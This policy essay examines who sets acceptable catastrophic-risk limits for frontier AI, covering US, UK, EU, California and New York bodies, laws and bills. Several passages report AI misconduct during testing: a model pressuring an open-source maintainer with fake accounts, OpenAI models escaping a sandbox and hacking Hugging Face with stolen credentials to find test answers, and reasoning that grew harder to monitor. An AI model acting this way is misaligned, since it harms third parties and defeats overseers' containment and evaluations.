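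A state can acquire the expertise quickly. Britain went from almost nothing to checking a leading developer's most serious safety judgment in about three years. Its government put £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023 and later that year turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its toughest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical".

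The institute has made mistakes too. A setup error gave the OpenAI models extra starting access. In an earlier test that staff ran with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and published its investigation, but public testers evidently need supervision as well. British ministers built the institute to test models and didn't give it the power to stop a release. Its record is therefore good evidence that a government can learn to estimate the danger, but it doesn't show how well a government would use a veto.

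### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Developers let it test their models before release under voluntary agreements. One of OpenAI's first requests is that Congress make the centre permanent and give it clear legal authority, which suggests that its position is insecure.

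CAISI has also had very little money. For 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million. A pending bill would authorise $100 million a year and move the centre out of NIST, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell, has a budget of roughly $7 billion, seventy times that amount, but it oversees thousands of manufacturers, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. With six companies to oversee, CAISI would have nearly $17 million for each, enough to pay for a serious team. Hiring that team on government salaries would be harder, and OpenAI wants Congress to let CAISI recruit quickly and pay competitively.

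Trump's June order made the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, responsible for evaluating the risks instead of CAISI, whereas OpenAI wanted civilian scientists to do it (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). Developers can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release, and the framework includes a classified threshold (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). Advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

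Officials may have good reasons to keep parts of the limit secret, since a precise list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But people cannot object to a limit they are not allowed to read. Nuclear regulators had similar worries about sabotage and still published their figures for tolerable risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more legal power than CAISI and is already using it. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is relying on its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices.

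Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. To apply this test, the FTC has to judge how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. In principle, it could rule that releasing a certain model was unfair. But Congress wrote the test for customers, not for a population exposed to a pandemic, and the FTC would be choosing a national risk tolerance in one enforcement case.

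The FTC can pursue a company that misleads people about its safety practices, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic's old commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels" gave the FTC more basis for a deception claim than the company's current recommendations to the industry do.

In November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

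To bring the suit under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. Even if they can show this, a judge hears only the parties' evidence and is badly placed to set a risk limit for the whole country and adjust it as the evidence changes. A win might also lead executives to stop admitting that their products are dangerous, as verdicts against car makers may have led General Motors to do. Still, a court can make a company answer under oath and then overrule it, which no evaluator or board committee can do.

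### How much power the companies would give a regulator

None of these bodies can refuse permission for a release in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both want the federal government to do more, but they disagree about whether it should have that power. Anthropic set out its position in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals that has the same title as Amodei's essay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
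|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable ones, with the thresholds still to be set | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Who evaluates | CAISI, once it has the capacity | The developer and at least one qualified independent evaluator |
| Who has the last word on release | The developer | The government, which can block or deter it |
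| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences" for breaking transparency, reporting and safety duties | Fines tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations |

OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with its statement that governments must determine the rules. A government can write rules without approving each product. American car makers, for example, certify their own vehicles against binding federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall. Under OpenAI's plan, however, CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and decide for itself what to do.

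OpenAI would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware. This is a reasonable way to protect companies from indefinite delays, but it would also let Congress loosen the check on developers by underfunding CAISI, without voting to change the check itself.

Anthropic's proposal would give the government a veto over models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It does not say how much risk is significant, so somebody would still have to decide. Congress gave the nuclear regulator a similarly vague instruction, and the regulator spent years turning it into numbers. Anthropic also wants safeguards against political favouritism, and Amodei would limit the veto to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three.

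### Limits that stop at the border

An American limit would not bind a developer in China, and the Trump administration is not trying to write one that would. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation argued for the "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many people in the industry regard this as a serious problem. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

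But this premise does not support the developers' conclusion, because a limit that a company sets for itself covers even fewer companies than a national one. A federal rule would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI at once. The danger from abroad might be a reason to make the rule less strict, because some of the risk would remain whatever Americans did, or a reason to negotiate a treaty. Governments are better placed than companies to do either. They also have most of the leverage. For example, Amodei wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to countries outside the coalition, which no company could arrange. Britain's nuclear regulator could not control French reactors near the British coast, but nobody took that as a reason to let British operators set their own limits.

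### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly asked developers to supervise themselves more carefully. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

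The Accord set no dates. A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). In December, the task force agreed on a timetable with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
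|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

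None of the four layers includes a level of acceptable risk. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to allow too much risk. The companies did not submit a risk tolerance for the government to approve, so the Accord is not ratification. It could still be useful, because the minimum standards due in January will give outsiders something definite to ask to see, and the signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

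### A standards body without a public regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led version that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The administration was also considering an independent watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

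Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of the standards body they are planning. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to a report by The Information recounted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies now hope to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing, incident reporting and the certification of auditors, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke them.

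The comparison with FINRA largely fails without government oversight. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Congress authorised this supervised self-regulation in 1938, a year before brokers set up FINRA's predecessor. The AI companies would be copying only the private part of the system, so a developer that disliked the new standards could presumably leave, and nobody answerable to voters could make the standards stricter.

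The new body might also weaken CAISI. Its planners have discussed whether it should take over the model testing that CAISI does now, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. If it did, CAISI would lose the experience it needs to become a competent regulator, and US public bodies would be even less ready to set the limit. According to the same report, the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming the new body's chief executive. He was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at a venture capital firm.

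In the companies' defence, they asked for supervision and the administration failed to provide it. Common standards would probably be better than none, and Congress could put the body under a public regulator later. But by then its founders would already have chosen its rules, staff and habits.

### Licensing private regulators

Dean Ball's private governance proposal would have a public body oversee private regulators. A legislature would authorise a commission to license regulators that were technically credible and independent of the industry. Each regulator would publish safety standards, certify the developers that chose to join, and audit them every year. Participating developers would be shielded from some lawsuits, but a developer that broke the standards could lose its certificate and this protection. The commission would review the regulators periodically and could revoke their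 licences.

Amodei accepts something similar, a "regulatory market" of private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, as an alternative to an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Private evaluators can pay market salaries and change their tests quickly. Officials only have to judge whether an evaluator is competent and honest, which is still difficult but easier than judging a frontier model.

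Developers could choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose, with invented figures, that three licensed bodies would accept yearly chances of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Developers that could not satisfy the stricter two would go to the third, and the effective national limit would be 1 in 100, which no legislature had chosen. The commission could prevent this by writing one risk tolerance into every licence and letting the regulators compete only on how well they measure risk. It would also have to deal with developers that never joined. OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbours from liability, which removes some of the incentive Ball's plan relies on.

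### Lobbying and the missing regulator

Developers are partly responsible for the lack of a competent regulator. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risk that the governor vetoed. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic opposed it at first but later wrote to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, attributes his mixed feelings to doubts about rigid requirements.

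OpenAI also wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI had worked out this override in far more detail than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Congress could pass the override and put off the rest, which would leave less public control than before. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

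Lobbying is not the only reason the US has no such regulator. Congress was slow long before AI companies existed, and disagreement within the administration stalled the supervised version of the Standards Authority. A company that spent years opposing regulators has a weak claim to set the limit itself on the grounds that no regulator exists. But this criticism applies to some developers much more than to others. Anthropic, for example, promises substantial money to promote its testing proposal.

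### Setting a limit without being an expert

A legislature can decide how much risk to accept from a technology without understanding the technology, because accepting a risk is a separate task from estimating it. Congress did something like this in 1958 when it passed the Delaney clause, which barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists then worked out which chemicals the clause covered.

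The clause also shows what can go wrong. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the ban began to cover risks that hardly anyone worried about. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after studies in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress suspended the ban. In 1996 Congress replaced the rule for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. It took decades to fix the unworkable limit it had set, but it did so in public, under pressure from people the limit affected.

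An AI limit would have the opposite weakness, because nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well, and whoever produced the estimate could make almost any model pass. A legislature could reduce this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer, which could not release a model without showing that its risk was below the limit. Congress would have to be willing to make the law much stricter in practice.

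### What an interim decision-maker owes the public

If the premises about speed, expertise and mandate are all correct today, somebody still has to decide about the next model, and only the developer is in a position to do it. Similarly, a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without consent. But the doctor does only what cannot wait, and once the patient wakes up, explains what happened and asks permission for anything further.

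By that standard, a developer that decides for the public owes it a full account of how much risk it has accepted and why. The developer should also say when its authority will end, for example on a fixed date or as soon as a public body with the power to block releases is ready. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly provide that account. Neither Amodei's plan for pacing AI nor OpenAI's blueprint sets an end date for the developer's authority, and under OpenAI's blueprint developers would keep the final decision even after CAISI was fully staffed.

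If an end date arrived and Congress had done nothing, the company would have to stop releasing models or extend its own mandate, and it would probably extend it. But it would have to do so openly and give reasons, which would be harder than simply carrying on. The comparison with the doctor is generous to developers, since few doctors cause the emergency they treat or make billions of dollars from treating it.

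### When the government wants more risk

A capable government might be no more careful than the developers, though their argument assumes it would be. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled with approval that Vice President Vance had tried to move the AI conversation "from safety to opportunity". At the signing of the Accord, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). That same month, Amodei, whose company sells AI, was asking for the industry to slow down.

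A developer may legitimately be stricter than the law, because a legal limit on risk is a maximum, like a speed limit. People who would have benefited from a model can complain about the delay, and people may die if a medical advance comes later, but in general they have no right to make a company sell them something it considers dangerous.

Official permission gives the less careful companies some claim to public authority for taking more risk, because voters can remove an administration that takes too many risks with their safety. But an administration that lets companies police themselves has only decided who chooses the level of risk. It has not named an acceptable level, held hearings on one or asked Congress to approve one. If it did so and the level was high, the developers would have a much stronger claim than they have now, at least over Americans, though people in other countries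 would bear the same risk without a vote.

Careful developers could agree on a stricter limit among themselves, but antitrust law is an obstacle. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable available safety measure, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal restriction has some justification, because competitors who jointly held back a product would be making national policy against the wishes of an elected government, even if they were right about the danger. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination needs government support. If a government prefers more risk, it can withhold that support, and each developer can then restrain only itself.

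## Laws that leave the threshold to the developer: the EU code and California's SB 53

The European Union and California have laws on catastrophic AI risk. Both require frontier developers to write down how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but neither sets a maximum level of risk, so each company chooses its own.

Governments can require disclosure, review or approval of a company's decision about how much risk is acceptable. Under a disclosure rule, the company decides and must truthfully tell officials or the public what it decided. Review goes further, because officials can question the decision and order changes. If approval is required, the company must wait until officials agree, as British nuclear operators did before they could restart a reactor. California's law is a disclosure rule with penalties for dishonesty. The EU combines disclosure with review, although its officials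 have been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers, the companies that put models on the market, when their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". This is, roughly, the risk that a model's most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. In July 2025 that covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not specify how small the remaining risk must be.

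The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet these duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with the most dangerous models. A company can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or it must show compliance some other way.

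Signatories write their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria". For each risk, the provider normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. In an invented example for biological weapons, a first-tier model provides only information users could find in a library, a second-tier model saves a trained biologist several weeks, and a third-tier model can guide a novice through the whole process. The provider might accept the second tier with filters in place and rule out the third. It has to justify these criteria and apply them to each model before release. It also has to leave a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards people might get around, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. It commits to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

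Another provider could accept the third tier with filters and still comply, if it justified the choice well enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers set the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release. This is an improvement, but a provider can still revise its framework between models. The provider must also state in its framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead, and it may state that they don't.

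The provider sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The provider does not need the Office's approval, so the lack of a reply does not mean officials have endorsed its criteria.

### What the AI Office can do about lax criteria

If EU officials conclude that a framework tolerates too much risk, their main powers are to demand documents under Article 91, evaluate the model themselves under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). Those measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

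The Commission can therefore overrule a developer, but it has no risk limit of its own to apply. It would have to argue that the developer's justification was inadequate or that the model itself was dangerous, and the developer could challenge a fine in court. The developer could also reply, with some merit, that it had set the criteria, as the Code directs.

The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

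By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, but it doesn't appear to have gone further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines.

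Understaffing may be one reason for the slow start. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside developers, and the Office has been asking outside experts how embedded evaluations should work.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does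 one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

SB 53 defines how severe a harm must be to count, but it doesn't limit how likely a developer may let that harm become. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched dangers, but a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance could both qualify, and the law doesn't forbid a developer from imposing either one.

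According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law would not apply at all to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches one. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The company can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law forbids materially false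 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks this is a very low floor. He said in Fortune (2026) that a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". That February the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, since SB 53 gives nobody grounds to complain that a framework accepts too much risk.

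### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill did not specify an acceptable probability of harm either, but the attorney general could have sued a developer over a dangerous model, and a court would then have had to decide how much risk was reasonable.

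Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it too covers only the largest models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

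New York followed a similar path with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version that prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The final act drops the ban, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law.

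The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It might use that power to make developers publish their estimates in a common format, which would be useful. It probably couldn't set a maximum risk, because an agency's rules have to stay within its statute, and this statute is mostly about disclosure.

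### A 1% yearly chance of fifty deaths

Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance each year that its model will help someone kill 50 people and seriously injure another with a chemical weapon. That is an average of one death every two years, and about a 9.6% chance of at least one such attack in ten years. The example includes the injured person because California's definition requires more than 50 people to be killed or seriously injured.

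In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site was intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The developer's 1% is fifty times that limit.

In the EU, the developer would have to justify its acceptance criteria and report to the AI Office before release. It would probably express those criteria as capability tiers, so the 1% figure might never appear in them. If officials calculated the figure, they could evaluate the model and demand stronger safeguards or a withdrawal. But they would first need to show a serious systemic risk at the level of the whole Union, and 50 deaths in one city might not be enough.

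In California, the developer could comply fully with SB 53 by writing "1% a year" in its framework, publishing the framework and staying within that limit. It is more likely to publish a capability threshold with no percentage. If its staff had privately estimated 1% and it told the public that the danger was negligible, the attorney general could pursue it for a misleading statement. A developer that never made an estimate would avoid that legal risk, so SB 53 gives AI companies a reason not to estimate the danger, somewhat like the one lawsuits gave General Motors.

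| Law | What the developer must do | Who could forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code | Justify its criteria and report to the AI Office before release | The Commission, if it shows a serious systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and be truthful about the risk | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, under a dedicated state office | Probably nobody |
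| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | A court, if the attorney general sued |

The people who could be harmed have no part in any of these procedures. They could read the framework, and in the EU they could file a complaint with the AI Office, but no law in the table requires the developer to ask them whether 1% is acceptable.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. KQED, citing OpenAI's description, reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through the company's network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might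 have the answers to their test, and they used stolen credentials to break into its servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, but by September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

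European officials did no better. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Commission could not yet enforce its rules when the attack happened.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. News reports on the suit mention older, more general laws but not SB 53. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, names the state's Unfair Competition Law, and Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. OpenAI objects that the state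 is singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

In California law, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI's testing exposed other people to an unreasonable danger, which is close to the question SB 1047 would have put to the courts. A California court may therefore be able to forbid a risk that SB 53 allows, but only through a slow and unpredictable lawsuit. California does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53.

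### Whether disclosure teaches officials enough

Supporters defend these laws as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes the fullest case. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code, wrote it with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It argues that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but the public may be seriously harmed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and officials check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

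Working under these laws can also prepare people to run a stricter system. One of Ziosi's co-authors now works at the California office that receives the developers' reports. Another works at Anthropic, so the companies are gaining some of this expertise too.

This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the disclosures being informative, and so far they have left large gaps. Neither system alerted officials to the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their different methods, baselines and formats make the results difficult to compare. An official who reads five such reports may learn a lot about each company but still be unable to tell which accepts the most risk. Ziosi and her co-authors also want better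 incident reporting and do not regard SB 53 as definitive.

SB 53 also doesn't specify what officials should do with the evidence. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require anyone to recommend how much risk those developers may take.

Critics worry that these laws make a private choice look like a public one. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over, and that companies present value judgments as technical results. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but its report did not say that the choice depended on whether overestimating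 or underestimating the model's abilities would be worse. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where such judgments are unavoidable. Each provider would have to record what it decided at each point and on what principle. Outsiders could then compare the companies and challenge them, but the companies would still make the decisions.

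The risk that a developer's own threshold will seem officially approved is more serious in Europe than in California. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, and customers may conclude that officials have judged its models safe enough, when officials may only have received a report. In California, a developer sued for negligence could tell the jury that it had complied with the state's catastrophic risk law. Complying with a statute is not usually a complete defence in American negligence cases, but it can help persuade a jury that the company was careful.

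Without these laws, however, the same companies would make the same choices with less explanation and no penalty for lying about them. A published framework gives journalists, employees and prosecutors commitments to hold a company to. This is useful even if the state never reviews the level of risk, as long as nobody mistakes the framework for the state's permission to impose that risk.

Lawmakers could have picked a probability the same way they picked a casualty threshold, so a lack of expertise does not explain why they left the probability out. California had no scientific finding that required it to draw the line at 50 casualties instead of 20 or 100, and New York's original act used 100.

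## Who would set the limit under the US bills of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would use California's figure of 50 casualties to decide when the federal government may stop a model, whereas California uses it only to decide which dangers a developer has to write about.

### From a paid evaluator to a federal judge

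Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check developers and their most capable models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to tell the department about any "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

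The evaluator would have 72 hours to report after the assessment ends, even if it discovered the danger earlier. An evaluator that found something alarming at the end of the first week of a six-week assessment could wait another five weeks and three days and still be on time, though a responsible one would report it sooner.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and no other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

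The court procedure would favour the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, although courts usually give some weight to a regulator's technical findings. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

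Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties, and few judges would ignore that risk when weighing a company's lost sales. Still, only the developer's lawyers would have an instruction from Congress to quote.

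### Fifty deaths and the word "imminent"

Some critics thought Anthropic was naming an acceptable death toll. Tech Times UK reported complaints that the draft let technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts" and put a price on human life. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage apparently wasn't a problem. These critics reacted much like jurors who heard about car makers' cost-benefit calculations, although Anthropic had not priced anyone's life.

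Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He added that the threshold would not excuse developers from liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that it was probably time to reconsider the figures. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and disputes most of it.

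Cimino is right that a threshold for state intervention does not permit everything below it. A law that lets the police tap phones only for serious crimes does not make shoplifting legal. If a model helped someone kill 40 people, the victims' families could still sue the developer.

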